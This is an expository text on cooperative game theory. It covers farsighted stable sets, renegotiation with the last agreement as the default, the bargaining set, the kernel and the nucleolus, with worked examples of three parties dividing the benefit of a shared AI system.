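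Lucas's ten-player game, which has no ordinary stable set, also has a farsighted one. Ray and Vohra show that the allocation that gives 0.9 to each odd-numbered player and 0.1 to each even-numbered player is a farsighted stable set by itself. They leave open whether every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set. They show that some games without transferable utility have none, using an example of three potential roommates, each of whom would leave one partner for the other in an endless cycle.

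### A veto holder who can walk out

When A holds the only key to the AI but needs B or C to sign off, an ordinary stable set can describe how B and C share what they get from A. Ray and Vohra find that when players are farsighted, every stable set instead fixes A's share at some number strictly between 0 and 1 and lets B and C divide the rest in any way.

The argument relies on either side being able to threaten a breakdown. If A gets less than its fixed share, A walks out, everyone drops to 0, and the three agree on new terms. If A gets more, B and C walk out together, with the same effect. A's share must be the same throughout the set because otherwise A could walk out of a division where it gets little and hold out for one where it gets more.

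The core division, (1, 0, 0), belongs to none of these sets. Under the theory, if B and C can act together, they can get any share of the benefit except all of it.

A one percent increase in the joint benefit overturns the conclusion that A can get any fixed share. If all three parties together produce 1.01 instead of 1, while A and one partner still produce 1, the core has an interior, in which A gets more than 0.99 and B and C get less than 0.01 each. Ray and Vohra show that every division in this interior is a farsighted stable set by itself and that no other farsighted stable sets exist, so A always gets nearly everything.

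The proof depends on how C's departure affects A and B. They lose nothing in the original game but 0.01 in the new one, so C may leave if a division gives it less than 0.01. The fixed-share sets can therefore no longer extend to such divisions, and the shortened sets fail to dominate every division outside them. The mathematics is sound, but nobody can measure the benefit of a shared AI to within one percent in advance, so the theory would be a poor guide to A's prospects.

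### Moves that nobody would choose

Farsighted dominance requires each coalition in a chain to gain by the end, but it doesn't require the coalition to make its best move. Vohra and Ray illustrate this with two players who start at a state a, where each gets 1. Player 1 can move to b, where both get 0. From b, only player 2 can move, either to c, where both get 10, or to d, where player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 20. Nobody can leave c or d.

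By the definition, c farsightedly dominates a, so a is unstable. But player 2 would choose d at b, and player 1 should foresee this and stay at a.

Michael Chwe's largest consistent set (1994) has the opposite fault. It keeps a state if every departure *might* end badly for someone who took part in it. If d gave player 2 only 5, player 2 would choose c, and player 1 could safely leave a. Chwe's set would still contain a, because of a move to d that player 2 would never make.

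Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, add two requirements. The first, which they call maximality, is that a coalition that moves must have no other move that leads to an outcome all its members prefer. The second is that all players must share the same expectation about what follows each state, regardless of how they reached it.

The equal-split pairs meet both conditions. From any other division, two players who each have less than 1/2 move directly to 1/2 each, the most anyone gets in the set.

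The discriminatory sets fail the requirement of shared expectations. Suppose C's fixed share is 0.2 and everyone expects a breakdown to lead to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). At (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), C has more than its fixed share, and A and B would have to leave together to correct this. A would then get 0.4 instead of 0.5, so A stays. A different expectation would fix this case but create a problem in another. In the game where A holds the only key, Dutta and Vohra find a stable set of a different form, in which A's share varies. One example is the set containing (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3).

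Vohra and Ray let expectations depend on history, so the outcome of a breakdown can depend on the quarrel that preceded it. But they are stricter about moves, requiring that no coalition, including one that wasn't due to move, can do better by stepping in at any point. Both the equal-split pairs and the discriminatory farsighted sets satisfy this condition.

Main simple solutions with unequal prices can fail it. Suppose player 4 wins with any one of players 1, 2 and 3, and those three also win together. The prices are 2/3 for player 4 and 1/3 for each of the others. At (0, 0, 0.36, 0.64), player 4 can gain by joining player 1 or player 2, which leaves player 3 with nothing. Player 3 can avoid this by leaving first. If the others share the 0.36 equally, the division becomes (0.12, 0.12, 0, 0.76). Player 4 now has more than its price, so it has no reason to move. Players 1, 2 and 3 all gain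 by uniting for 1/3 each.

Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma that the published paper's main theorem depends on. The lemma holds if, when some members leave a coalition, what happens to the rest does not depend on the affairs of outsiders. Dividing equally whatever the departing members gave up satisfies this condition, so the flaw matters less for the majority game than for more complicated ones.

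Of the stable sets for the three holders of the AI, the equal-split pairs are therefore the most plausible description of farsighted parties because, unlike a guaranteed share for C, they don't require expectations that vary with history.

### Renegotiation with the last agreement as the default

The theories so far specify what coalitions can do but not who speaks when. Another approach writes down a procedure and looks for its equilibria. An AI's instructions stay in force until somebody changes them, which suggests a procedure where the last agreement is the default for the next round. (In one-off bargaining, by contrast, the first agreement ends the game.)

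Anastassios Kalandrakis's *A Three-Player Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Game* (2004) studies a game in which three players divide a new prize of 1 in every period. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if two of the three vote for it. If it fails, the players get the default, which is the previous period's division.

Kalandrakis found an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current default. However patient the players are and wherever they start, the proposer eventually takes the whole prize in every period.

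Once this has begun, it continues. If the default is (1, 0, 0) and C proposes (0, 0, 1), B gets nothing in either case and has the same chance of being the next proposer, so B is indifferent and votes yes. An equal split between A and B does not protect them either. If A then proposes to take everything, C votes yes, because C has nothing to lose now and can take the whole prize more easily on its own turn if the default leaves two players with nothing.

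The long-run outcomes are thus the three winner-takes-all divisions, which are exactly those the farsighted sets above leave out. They don't form an ordinary stable set either. Only one player can gain from a move to any one of them, so they dominate no other division.

Vincent Anesi found a closer connection in *Noncooperative Foundations of Stable Sets in Voting Games* (2010), where voters choose repeatedly from a finite list of alternatives and the last choice is again the default. If the voters are patient enough, every von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set is the set of lasting outcomes of some equilibrium. The converse is false. Anesi gives an example under majority rule of an equilibrium whose lasting outcomes do not form a stable set.

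*Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default* (2015), by Anesi and Daniel Seidmann, extends the approach to dividing a prize. Their construction gives a second equilibrium of the three-player procedure, with a very different result. In this equilibrium, A always offers an even split to B when proposing, B offers one to C, and C offers one to A. Once two players share the prize equally, they reject every change, and an indifferent player votes for the default.

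To check that A would keep to this, let δ be the weight that a player puts on the next period relative to the present one. If A abandons an equal split, A gets at most 1 in the current period. After that, A ends up in the new pair with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 per period on average. Keeping the agreement is better if

1/2 > (1 − δ) + δ/3,

that is, if δ is greater than 3/4. The same condition makes a player accept an even split when someone offers it. The first proposer and the chosen partner then share the prize for good.

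So under the same rules, sufficiently patient players may either settle into a lasting alliance or give everything to a new proposer each period, and the rules alone aren't enough to predict which.

Patient players can waste part of the prize. If 0.4 replaces 1/2 in the equilibrium above, each pair leaves 0.2 unused. When δ is greater than 9/11, A and B still reject a proposal to take 0.5 each. Both would gain immediately, but they expect any departure from the accepted divisions to reopen the bargaining, which could leave either of them out of the next pair. Anesi and Seidmann prove that such waste is possible whenever a proposal can pass without unanimous support.

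The link to stable sets is stronger when some players have a veto. Anesi and Duggan (2015) assume patient players, an oligarchic voting rule (the veto players can win together without anyone else) and at least one veto player who has a chance to propose. Under these conditions, a set of alternatives is the set of lasting outcomes of an equilibrium if and only if it is a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set.

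Unanimity among the three holders is a rule of this type, and it shows how much the outcome depends on the default. In Ray and Vohra's theory, a party with a veto can walk out and reduce everyone to 0, but when the last agreement stays in force, a veto only preserves it. Each party can then keep its present share by rejecting every change, so once the three have agreed on a division that wastes nothing, nobody can bargain for more.

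## The bargaining set: objections that can be answered

Stable sets and repeated bargaining both leave the three holders of the AI with a wide range of possible divisions. In the early 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler took a more modest approach. They considered partners who already work together and asked whether one could back up a demand for a larger share with a threat that another couldn't answer. They didn't ask where a chain of moves would end.

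### Objections and counterobjections

Suppose A, B and C run the AI together and are discussing the division (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). C objects that A gets too much, since C and B could change the instructions together, giving B 0.6 and C 0.4, and both would gain. To answer, A would have to show that it could keep its 0.5 without C. A would need B's help, and B would want at least the 0.6 that C offered. That adds up to 1.1, more than the whole prize, so A has no answer.

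The general definitions come from Davis and Maschler's *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games* (1963). They start with a coalition structure and a division x in which each coalition divides exactly what it can secure and no player gets less than they could alone. Let i and j be two members of the same coalition.

- An objection of i against j is a coalition S that contains i but not j, together with a division y of v(S). The division must give i more than x does, and every other member of S at least as much as x does.
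- A counterobjection of j is a coalition T that contains j but not i, together with a division z of v(T). The division must give every member of T at least as much as x does, and every member who is also in S at least as much as y does.

An objection is justified if it has no counterobjection. The bargaining set contains every combination of a coalition structure and a division at which nobody has a justified objection.

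Aumann and Maschler (1964) had introduced the idea in *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games*, which circulated earlier but came out later. Lazarova, Borm and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Bargaining Set Based on External and Internal Stability* that Aumann and Maschler defined several bargaining sets but studied only one in depth, which was not the one above. The version they studied included coalitional rationality, which requires every group inside a coalition to receive at least what it could secure by itself. If all three holders of the AI stay together, each pair must receive at least 1, and these are the same requirements that make the core empty. The original version therefore has no stable division for the three-party coalition, although it has one for each pair. Davis and Maschler require only that each player receive at least what they could get alone.

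### Values in the majority game

C's objection to A follows a general rule. Suppose i objects to j by turning to the third player, k. To gain, i must keep more than x_i, so i can offer k any amount below 1 − x_i. To answer, j must keep at least x_j, so j can offer k at most 1 − x_j. The objection is justified if i offers more than j can match. Such an offer exists exactly when

1 − x_j < 1 − x_i, that is, when x_i < x_j.

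(It always gives k at least x_k, because the three shares add up to 1.) So one player has a justified objection against another exactly when the other has a larger share.

If all three parties stay together, the only division without a justified objection is therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If A and B form a pair, each can threaten to leave the other for C, and the same calculation gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). C gets nothing and would gladly join either, but can't object, because only partners can object to each other. If nobody cooperates, each party gets 0 and has no partner to object to, so (0, 0, 0) is also in the bargaining set.

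The bargaining set gives pairs the same divisions as the symmetric stable set. For a coalition of all three players, it allows only equal division, a third each, and no stable set consists of that division alone.

The bargaining set gives unequal parties unequal shares. Suppose A knows the system best, so that B and C can secure only 0.8 without A, while the other two pairs and the full group can still secure 1. If A and B form a pair, A can offer C anything below 1 − x_A, which equals x_B, and B can offer C at most 0.8 − x_B. Neither has a justified objection when these limits are equal, at x_B = 0.4, which gives the division (0.6, 0.4, 0). If B and C form a pair instead, they get 0.4 each. If all three join, A gets 7/15 and the others get 4/15 each, so A gets 0.2 more than B, as in the pair.

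When the core isn't empty, it lies inside the bargaining set of the full group, because nobody has any objection to a core division. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) reports that the two sets are then identical with three or four players, but that the bargaining set can be larger with five. If A holds the only key to the AI and needs one of the others to sign off, the bargaining set gives everything to A. B cannot answer A's threat to work with C, because B and C can secure nothing without A. The bargaining set has no counterpart to the stable set in which B and C collude.

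### The coalitions are given

The bargaining set doesn't predict whether the holders of the AI will form a pair, work as a group of three or fail to cooperate at all. Shimomura (2021), in *The Bargaining Set and Coalition Formation*, notes that in games with transferable utility the set contains a division for every coalition structure. This includes the structure in which the parties waste the whole prize.

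The bargaining set's predictions are therefore conditional. If a pair forms, it should share equally, and if all three work together, each should get a third. An observer can check both claims. But A and B would each get more as a pair, which is an obvious reason for them to leave C. The lecture notes *The bargaining set* explain that this reason doesn't count because an objection is meant to obtain a transfer from a partner while the coalitions stay as they are. At equal thirds, A can tell C that A could get 1/2 by pairing with B. C can reply that it could do the same, so A has no claim to part of C's third.

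### Why every coalition structure has a stable division

Davis and Maschler call i stronger than j at a given division if i has a justified objection against j. In the majority game, the "stronger" of two players is the poorer one, because the word describes the player's claim to a larger share. The existence proof relies on this relation having no cycles.

Suppose three players formed a cycle, with A stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. Each would then have a justified objection against the next, using some coalition. The excess of a coalition is what it could secure minus what its members now receive.

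1. Choose the coalition with the largest excess among the three. Say it is A's. It contains A but not B.
2. C has a justified objection against A. If A's coalition left out C, A could use it to answer. It has at least as much excess as C's coalition, and C has already kept part of that excess as its own gain. A's coalition could therefore match everything C had promised to shared members and still give its other members what they have now. Since A has no answer, the coalition must contain C.
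3. B has a justified objection against C. By the same reasoning, A's coalition must contain B.
4. But A's coalition can't contain B, because A used it to object to B.

The argument rules out cycles of any length, so at every division at least one player is not weaker than any other. Otherwise one could start with any player, keep moving to someone stronger, and eventually return to a player already visited, which would complete a cycle.

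The rest of the proof is geometric. With three players, the possible divisions form a triangle. A's region is the set of divisions where A is weaker than nobody, and B's and C's regions are defined the same way. The regions include their boundaries, and together they cover the triangle. A's region also contains the whole edge where A gets nothing, because A can answer any objection there by standing alone and still getting nothing. A lemma that Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz proved in 1929 implies that regions like these share a point. At that point no player is weaker than another, so nobody has a justified objection. In the majority game, A's region consists of the divisions where no one has less than A, and the three regions meet only at equal thirds.

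This argument shows that any one coalition can find a stable division while payments outside it stay fixed. If there are several coalitions, changing the division in one may make the division in another unstable. Bezalel Peleg (1963) proved that all the divisions can be stable at the same time. A later proof uses the kernel, which always lies inside the bargaining set and is never empty.

### A large share for a party with no vote

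The bargaining set is never empty, but it may include some strange divisions. *The bargaining set* gives an example with six players, five of whom have one vote each. Any three votes win a prize of 1. The sixth player has no vote, so adds nothing to any coalition. Yet the bargaining set contains the division that gives each voter 1/7 and the voteless player 2/7.

To see why, suppose one voter objects to the voteless player and proposes a winning coalition with two other voters. The objector must keep more than 1/7, so the other two share less than 6/7, and one of them gets less than 3/7. The voteless player can respond by forming a coalition with that voter and the two voters left out. Those three need less than 3/7 + 1/7 + 1/7 = 5/7 in total, which leaves more than the 2/7 the voteless player wants to keep. Objections with larger coalitions fail for similar reasons.

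The three voters in the counterobjection don't need the voteless player. They could drop it and share its 2/7, but the definition doesn't consider this. If five founders shared an AI with an outside adviser, the bargaining set would therefore permit an agreement that gives the adviser twice as much as any founder. This is a reason not to treat every agreement in the set as fair.

If players could be given less than they could get alone, some results would be even stranger. In a seven-player majority game, one player could pay 1/5 while the other six received 1/5 each. The paying player could object by leaving and getting 0, but four of the others could answer by forming a majority.

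### Three complaints about what counts as an answer

Lin Zhou criticised the definitions of objection and counterobjection in *A New Bargaining Set of an N-Person Game and Endogenous Coalition Formation* (1994). Iñarra and colleagues set out his three complaints and give an example that illustrates one of them. Players A and B can secure 2.1 together, as can any two of C, D and E. All five can secure 5 together, and they consider a division of 1 each. A objects to C by proposing to leave with B for 1.05 each. C can answer by proposing to leave with D, since C and D can also secure 2.1. But A and B don't need C or D, so they can leave whatever C does. Anderson, Trockel and Zhou observe in *Nonconvergence of the Mas-Colell and Zhou Bargaining Sets* (1994) that a counterobjection using none of the objecting coalition's members has little power to deter that coalition.

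Zhou also asked why the members of a counterobjection only have to match what they already have, when the objector must gain. In the extreme case, a player with nothing can counterobject by standing alone and still getting nothing. This is harmless, because nobody can demand a share from a player who has none, and the existence proof uses it. But if the objecting and counterobjecting coalitions have no members in common, it is hard to see why A should abandon a profitable plan because C could leave and be no better off.

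His remaining complaint concerns the leader, the player who makes the objection. A counterobjection must exclude the leader, so the same proposal can be justified or not depending on who makes it, even though its members would do the same thing either way. Suppose the division is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the proposal is that B take 0.6 and C take 0.4. If C makes this objection against A, A must win over B, which is impossible because A's 0.5 and B's 0.6 add up to more than the 1 available. If B makes it, A can answer by winning over C, since A's 0.5 and C's 0.4 add up to 0.9.

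Of these complaints, only the one about the leader affects the majority game, because any two pairs in it share a member and, when each player gets a third, j can always offer k more than i does and still gain.

### Two repairs and what they give up

Andreu Mas-Colell removed the leader in *An equivalence theorem for a bargaining set* (1989). In his version, a coalition objects to the division as a whole. Any other coalition can answer, but at least one of its members must do strictly better than the minimum an answer requires. This deals with the complaints about the leader and about merely matching the status quo. A coalition that shares no members with the objecting one can still answer.

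The drawback is a much less exact prediction. Suppose all three holders of the AI work together, and B and C object to what A gets. However B and C divide the prize, one of them gets at most 1/2. If A has less than 1/2, A can offer that party a little more than it would get under B and C's plan and still keep its own share. If A has 1/2 or more, B and C can take 1/2 each and A has no answer. So Mas-Colell's set contains every three-way division in which each party gets less than half. It includes (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), to which C has a justified objection under the Davis–Maschler definition. As Shimomura notes, Mas-Colell himself warned that his set "can be quite large".

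Zhou added the requirement that the two coalitions overlap and that each contain someone who isn't in the other. Those answering an objection must then compete for some of the objectors' partners. He also let the coalition structure vary, hoping to predict both which coalitions form and how they share.

In the majority game, his version rules out a complete failure to cooperate. All three parties can object to (0, 0, 0) by proposing a third each, and no coalition can answer because nobody is outside the full group. But his version still allows any pair to form and take half each, and it allows every three-way division in which nobody gets more than half. It therefore can't predict whether C will be left out, and it no longer predicts exactly a third each.

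In the five-player game, Zhou's version excludes the equal division because A and B can leave and get 1.05 each, and nobody can tempt either of them away. It allows the division that gives A and B 1.05 each and the other three 29/30 each. If C and D threaten to leave, E can answer by bidding for one of them. This is an improvement, because A and B have a real threat to leave, while C, D and E can only compete with one another for partners.

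However, the excluded equal division is also the game's nucleolus, the single division that makes the largest excess as small as possible. The nucleolus therefore can no longer be used to choose one member of the set.

Both repairs also do badly in large markets. Anderson and colleagues study an economy with two goods and two types of trader, and add traders of each type. The competitive outcome treats both types equally, but any division between the types that leaves neither worse off than without trade belongs to both Mas-Colell's set and Zhou's at infinitely many sizes of the economy. In the same economies the Davis–Maschler set shrinks towards the competitive outcome, so naming a leader makes the concept far more precise, even though the leader looks arbitrary in a single example. Mas-Colell had proved that his set contains only competitive outcomes when there is a continuum of traders,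 but this result doesn't carry over to large finite numbers.

### Would anyone make an objection that has an answer?

All these versions assume that players won't act on an objection if somebody can answer it. *The bargaining set* justifies this by arguing that nobody would follow the objector, but that is wrong in the majority game. Suppose the parties have a third each and A offers C 0.4 to join it against B. C gets 0.4 if B doesn't answer, and B must offer C at least 0.4 if it does. C gains either way, so it has good reason to encourage A.

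Only A has anything to fear. A would keep 0.6 if B failed to answer and might get nothing if B succeeded. If A cares only about its average payoff, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance that B fails is greater than 5/9, since 5/9 of 0.6 is the third that A already has. By offering C barely more than a third, A could bring this figure down to almost 1/2. So the assumption is reasonable if B can answer quickly and reliably, and much less so if B might not find out in time. (If A and C could shut B out for good, B's answer would come too late.)

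B's answer might not last either, because A could respond to it. In 1989 Bhaskar Dutta and colleagues proposed a "consistent" bargaining set, in which a counterobjection counts only if it survives further counterobjections, and so on. According to Iñarra and colleagues, this set is the same as Mas-Colell's in three-player games where coalitions lose nothing by merging. With four players, however, the consistent set can be empty, which is the problem the bargaining set was meant to solve.

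A defender can reply that an objection is an argument about shares and need not be a plan to leave. When A asks B for more because A could work with C, B can answer that it could work with C on the same terms. A's outside option then gives B no reason to accept a smaller share, even if A might still decide to leave. This reply supports equal thirds as a division the partners can defend to one another, but it doesn't support a prediction that the three will stay together.

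A suitable procedure can also make players behave according to the logic of objections. An objection and its answer usually can't both happen, since A and B can't each form a pair with C. Iñarra and colleagues describe a procedure by Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra for exchange economies that avoids this problem. One player makes a proposal and the others accept or reject it, and the outcome of a rejection depends on who rejects. If everyone accepts, the proposer must still decide whether to ratify. When players look ahead at every stage, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the divisions in the bargaining set.

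## The kernel: equal threats between each pair

*The kernel of a cooperative game* (Davis and Maschler, 1965) introduced a stricter test than the bargaining set. In the bargaining set, a partner facing an objection only needs to find an answer, even if the objector has much better alternatives. The kernel requires the two partners' best alternatives to be worth the same.

### What one partner could gain without another

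Suppose A, B and C run the AI together and the division is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). B could leave A out and team up with C to secure 1. B and C now hold 0.5 between them, so they would gain 0.5. A could also leave B out and team up with C, but A and C already hold 0.7, so they would gain only 0.3. B therefore has the stronger threat against A.

The surplus of player i against player j is the largest excess among the coalitions that contain i and not j:

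s_ij(x) = max e(S, x), over all coalitions S that contain i and not j.

In the example, s_BA is 0.5 and s_AB is 0.3. These values are optimistic measures of a threat, because B would gain the whole 0.5 only if C agreed to join B and still receive just 0.2.

Like the bargaining set, the kernel takes the coalition structure as given and compares only partners. A division is in the kernel if, for every two partners i and j, either s_ij = s_ji or the one with the smaller surplus gets only the amount that player could get alone. The partner with the smaller surplus ought to give something up, but a player already at this minimum cannot.

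For example, suppose A and B work together and earn 0.2, while A and C could earn 1 and B and C could earn nothing. A's surplus against B is at least 0.8, and B's surplus against A is at most 0. No division of the 0.2 makes the two surpluses equal, so in the kernel A gets all of it.

In the majority game, if all three players work together, i can leave j and join the third player. As before, a pair's excess equals the share of the player it leaves out, so the surplus of i against j is j's share. (Acting alone is never better, since i would lose x_i.) Two players' surpluses against each other are therefore equal only when their shares are equal. The exception never applies, because the player with the smaller surplus has the larger share, which is above zero. The kernel for all three players is therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

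If A and B form a pair, C holds nothing and the same calculation gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).

These are the same divisions as in the bargaining set. The two concepts also agree when B and C can secure only 0.8 without A. If A and B pair up in that case, they again divide the prize (0.6, 0.4, 0). We therefore could not tell which concept better describes three parties by watching them share an AI.

### Why the kernel lies in the bargaining set

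Take a division in the kernel and suppose that i objects to j with a coalition S. The lecture notes *The Kernel* prove that j always has an answer:

1. If j is at its minimum, j can answer by standing alone.
2. Otherwise, j's surplus against i is at least as large as i's surplus against j. So there is a coalition T that contains j, leaves out i, and has at least as much excess as S.
3. Since i keeps part of the excess of S, T can match whatever i promised to the members they share, as in the earlier proof that justified objections never form a cycle. This gives j a counterobjection.

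The bargaining set can be larger than the kernel. In the earlier example of five founders and an adviser with no vote, the bargaining set includes a division that gives each founder 1/7 and the adviser 2/7. A founder can form a majority with two other founders. Together they hold 3/7, so the founder's surplus against the adviser is 4/7. The adviser also needs three founders to win, but that coalition already holds 5/7, so the adviser's surplus against a founder left out of it is only 2/7. Because the founder's surplus is larger and the adviser receives more than the 0 it could get alone, this division is not in the kernel.

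The same is true of any positive payment to the adviser. The kernel gives identical players identical shares, so each founder gets 1/5 and the adviser gets nothing. More generally, Maschler and Peleg (1966) prove in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel* that if player k adds at least as much as player l to every coalition that contains neither, k gets at least as much as l in every division in the kernel. This makes the kernel a safer guide than the bargaining set for an agreement among parties who contribute different amounts.

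### The nucleolus

Suppose three parties can produce 42 together. None can secure anything alone, but A and B can secure 20 as a pair, A and C 30, and B and C 40. The core is empty because the three pairs' amounts add up to 90, which is more than twice 42.

An equal division gives each party 14. B and C then hold 28 but could secure 40, so their excess is 12. A and C have an excess of 2, and A and B have an excess of −8. How small could the parties make the largest excess?

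The pairs' excesses always add up to 90 − 2 × 42 = 6, so the largest can't be less than 2. It is 2 only if all three are 2. B and C must then hold 38, which leaves 4 for A. By the same reasoning, B gets 14 and C gets 24. This division, (4, 14, 24), is the nucleolus of the game. It is also in the kernel for the full group, since every party's surplus against every other is 2, and it is the only division in that kernel.

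David Schmeidler defined the nucleolus in 1969. Each imputation has a list of the excesses of all the coalitions, ordered from largest to smallest. One imputation is better than another if its largest excess is smaller. If their largest excesses are equal, the comparison moves to the next largest, and so on. The nucleolus is the imputation with the best list.

The later entries can decide which division is better. The division (4, 24, 14) and the equal split have the same two largest excesses, 12 and 2, but the third largest is −4 for (4, 24, 14) and −8 for the equal split. The equal split is therefore better, although both are worse than (4, 14, 24).

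In the majority game the nucleolus for the full group is a third each, the only division in the least core.

Iñarra and colleagues compare the nucleolus to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off, with coalitions in place of people. This difference matters when the nucleolus is used as a rule of fairness, because it can leave the poorest party with less than an equal split would. In the example, an equal split gives each party 14, and the worst-treated coalition is B and C. The nucleolus takes 10 from A to improve that coalition's position, which leaves A the poorest party at (4, 14, 24).

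Another drawback of the nucleolus as a rule for an agreement is that a member of a coalition may get less when the coalition becomes more productive and everything else stays the same. Iñarra and colleagues report that this can happen with as few as four players. That member would then have a reason to keep the coalition from improving.

### Why both always exist

The imputations form a closed and bounded set, and the largest excess changes continuously as the shares change, so some imputation minimizes it. The imputations that minimize it also form a closed and bounded set, so some of them minimize the next largest excess, and so on. There are finitely many coalitions, so the process ends with at least one imputation.

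Two different divisions can't tie for the best list. Suppose they did. At the point halfway between them, each coalition's excess is the average of its excesses at the two divisions. As we go down the list from the top, a coalition with the same excess at both divisions keeps it at the halfway point. We must eventually reach a coalition whose excess differs, and averaging lowers the higher of its two excesses. The halfway point would then have a better list than either division, which contradicts the assumption that theirs were the best.

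The nucleolus always lies in the kernel. Suppose a division is not in the kernel, so that B has a larger surplus against A than A has against B, and A is above its minimum. Moving a tiny amount from A to B lowers the excess of every coalition that contains B but not A, and raises the excess of every coalition that contains A but not B. The largest of the excesses that change belongs to a coalition with B and without A, so it falls. If the transfer is small enough, the rising excesses all stay below the original level of that largest excess. The list of excesses therefore improves, so the original division is not the nucleolus.

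So the kernel contains at least one division for every coalition structure that has an imputation, and therefore so does the bargaining set.

Maschler and Peleg had already proved by algebra that the kernel is never empty. Earlier proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous functions leave at least one point unmoved. The algebraic method also shows that when the core is not empty, the kernel for the full group contains a core division.

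However, the kernel can contain more than one division. Maschler and Peleg worked out how large it can be. For a full group of three players it consists only of isolated points, but for four it can contain a line segment, and for ten it can have as many as five dimensions. A founding agreement among a large group would therefore need a further rule, such as the nucleolus, to choose among the divisions in the kernel.

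### Payments that lead to the kernel

Richard Stearns (1968) found a way to reach the kernel by a series of payments. When two partners have unequal surpluses, the one with the smaller surplus pays the other half the difference, or as much as it can without going below its minimum. Paying half the difference makes the surpluses equal, because the payment raises one by as much as it lowers the other. The payment may also upset the balance between either of them and someone else, so the process has to continue with another pair.

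Suppose the division of the AI's benefit is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A's surplus against B is 0.3, and B's surplus against A is 0.6. A gives B half the difference, 0.15, and the division becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). A and C are still unequal, so A gives C 0.175, and the division becomes (0.275, 0.45, 0.275). Now B has more than A, so B gives A 0.0875, and the division becomes (0.3625, 0.3625, 0.275). A then gives some to C, and so on.

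After the first payment, two parties always have equal shares, and each further payment halves the gap between them and the remaining party. The division approaches a third each but never reaches it. In other cases the process may finish after a single payment, as it does in the game worth 42 when each party starts with 14. C's surplus against A is 12 and A's surplus against C is −8, so A pays C 10 and the division becomes (4, 14, 24).

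In the 1990s Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus adapted the procedure for software agents that form coalitions to carry out tasks. According to *The Kernel*, their algorithm finds the two partners with the largest difference in surpluses, makes a payment between them, and repeats this until the largest remaining difference is a small enough fraction of the coalition's value. Choosing the largest difference can save time. From (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the first payment would go from A to C and give (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), which is already close to equal. With a tolerance of 1 percent, this method takes four payments, compared with seven in the order used above.

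The procedure works well for calculating a division, but it doesn't explain why self-interested parties would agree to one. A starts with 0.6 and has to be persuaded to give B 0.15. B can point out that it has the better alternative, but A might prefer to wait and see whether B can win over C. Designers of software agents can avoid this problem by programming the agents to make the payments.

### Does the kernel compare different people's gains?

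Calling two threats equal seems to require comparing what one party would gain with what another would gain, and critics have objected to this comparison. A tenth of the AI's computing time might be essential to a small company and almost worthless to a government with plenty of its own. If each could gain a tenth by leaving the other, why should their threats count as equal?

Maschler and Peleg partly accepted the point. They wrote that the kernel reflects a balance of power among the players if payoffs are measured in utility that can be compared between people. If payoffs are measured only in money, equal surpluses may matter very differently to the parties.

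Maschler, Peleg and Lloyd Shapley offered a different interpretation in 1979, in which each pair splits its bargaining range in half. Suppose that the three parties can produce 6 together, while A and B can secure 4, A and C can secure 3, and B and C can secure 2. The core is not empty this time, and the kernel is (3, 2, 1). Keep C's share at 1, so that A and B divide the other 5. A needs at least 2, because A and C can secure 3, and B needs at least 1, because B and C can secure 2. A's share can therefore be anything from 2 to 4 without leaving the core. This is the pair's bargaining range, and the kernel puts A's share at the midpoint, 3. The same is true of the other two pairs.

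A midpoint doesn't depend on the units we use for each party's payoff. If we counted A's payoff in dollars and B's in cents, the numbers at the ends of the range would change, but the point halfway between them would be the same division. So the parties can identify it without knowing whether a dollar is worth more to A or to B.

The kernel can be much smaller than the bargaining set. In this example, the bargaining set for the full group contains every core division, including (4, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1), but the kernel contains only the division in the middle of the core.

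The argument as it stands applies only to divisions in the core, which is no help when the core is empty. Roberto Serrano extended it in 1997. Take any two players i and j, and leave everyone else's share as it is. Let w_i be the most that i could get without j, by choosing partners from among the others and paying them what they receive now. The surplus of i against j is then w_i − x_i. If the two surpluses are equal, a little algebra gives

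x_i = w_i + ½(x_i + x_j − w_i − w_j).

Each player gets the value of its outside option plus half of whatever remains of their joint share.

In the game worth 42, A and B together get 18 at (4, 14, 24). Without B, A could secure 30 with C, give C its 24 and keep 6. Without A, B could secure 40 with C and keep 16. These outside options total 22, which is 4 more than the pair has. A and B share the shortage equally, so each gets 2 less than its outside option. The other two pairs are also 4 short and do the same. When the core is empty, partners may therefore be splitting a loss equally.

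Serrano's formula addresses the objection about comparing utilities, but it doesn't explain why the parties should split the difference equally. A party that can easily wait might insist on more than half. Iñarra and colleagues note that Orshan and Sudhölter have studied kernels with unequal splits. An equal split is natural when the two parties differ only in their outside options, which the formula already takes into account.

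The formula also assumes that the parties can pass value to each other one for one. Serrano and Shimomura extended the kernel to games where they can't, by finding the rate at which the two parties could trade payoffs at a given division and splitting the range at that rate. For two players with an ordinary bargaining problem, this gives the Nash bargaining solution. But the extended kernel can be empty, so it loses one of the main advantages of the original.

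### Rules that single out the kernel

In 1986 Bezalel Peleg showed that a short list of requirements leads to the kernel. He considered the full group and the version without the exception for players at their minimum, which theorists call the prekernel. (For the full group the two versions are the same if a player who joins a coalition never makes it produce less than they could separately.)

A two-player rule is determined if it always gives an answer, divides the whole prize, treats identical players alike, and does not depend on the unit of account or on fixed sums that players already own. Subtracting what each player could get alone leaves the two in identical positions, so the rule must divide the rest equally.

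Two more requirements extend this to larger groups. Consistency means that if a division is acceptable for the whole group, each subgroup's part is still acceptable when the subgroup reconsiders how to divide it, with outside options calculated as above. Converse consistency means that if every pair's part is acceptable in this way, so is the whole division. Peleg proved that only the prekernel meets all these requirements in every game.

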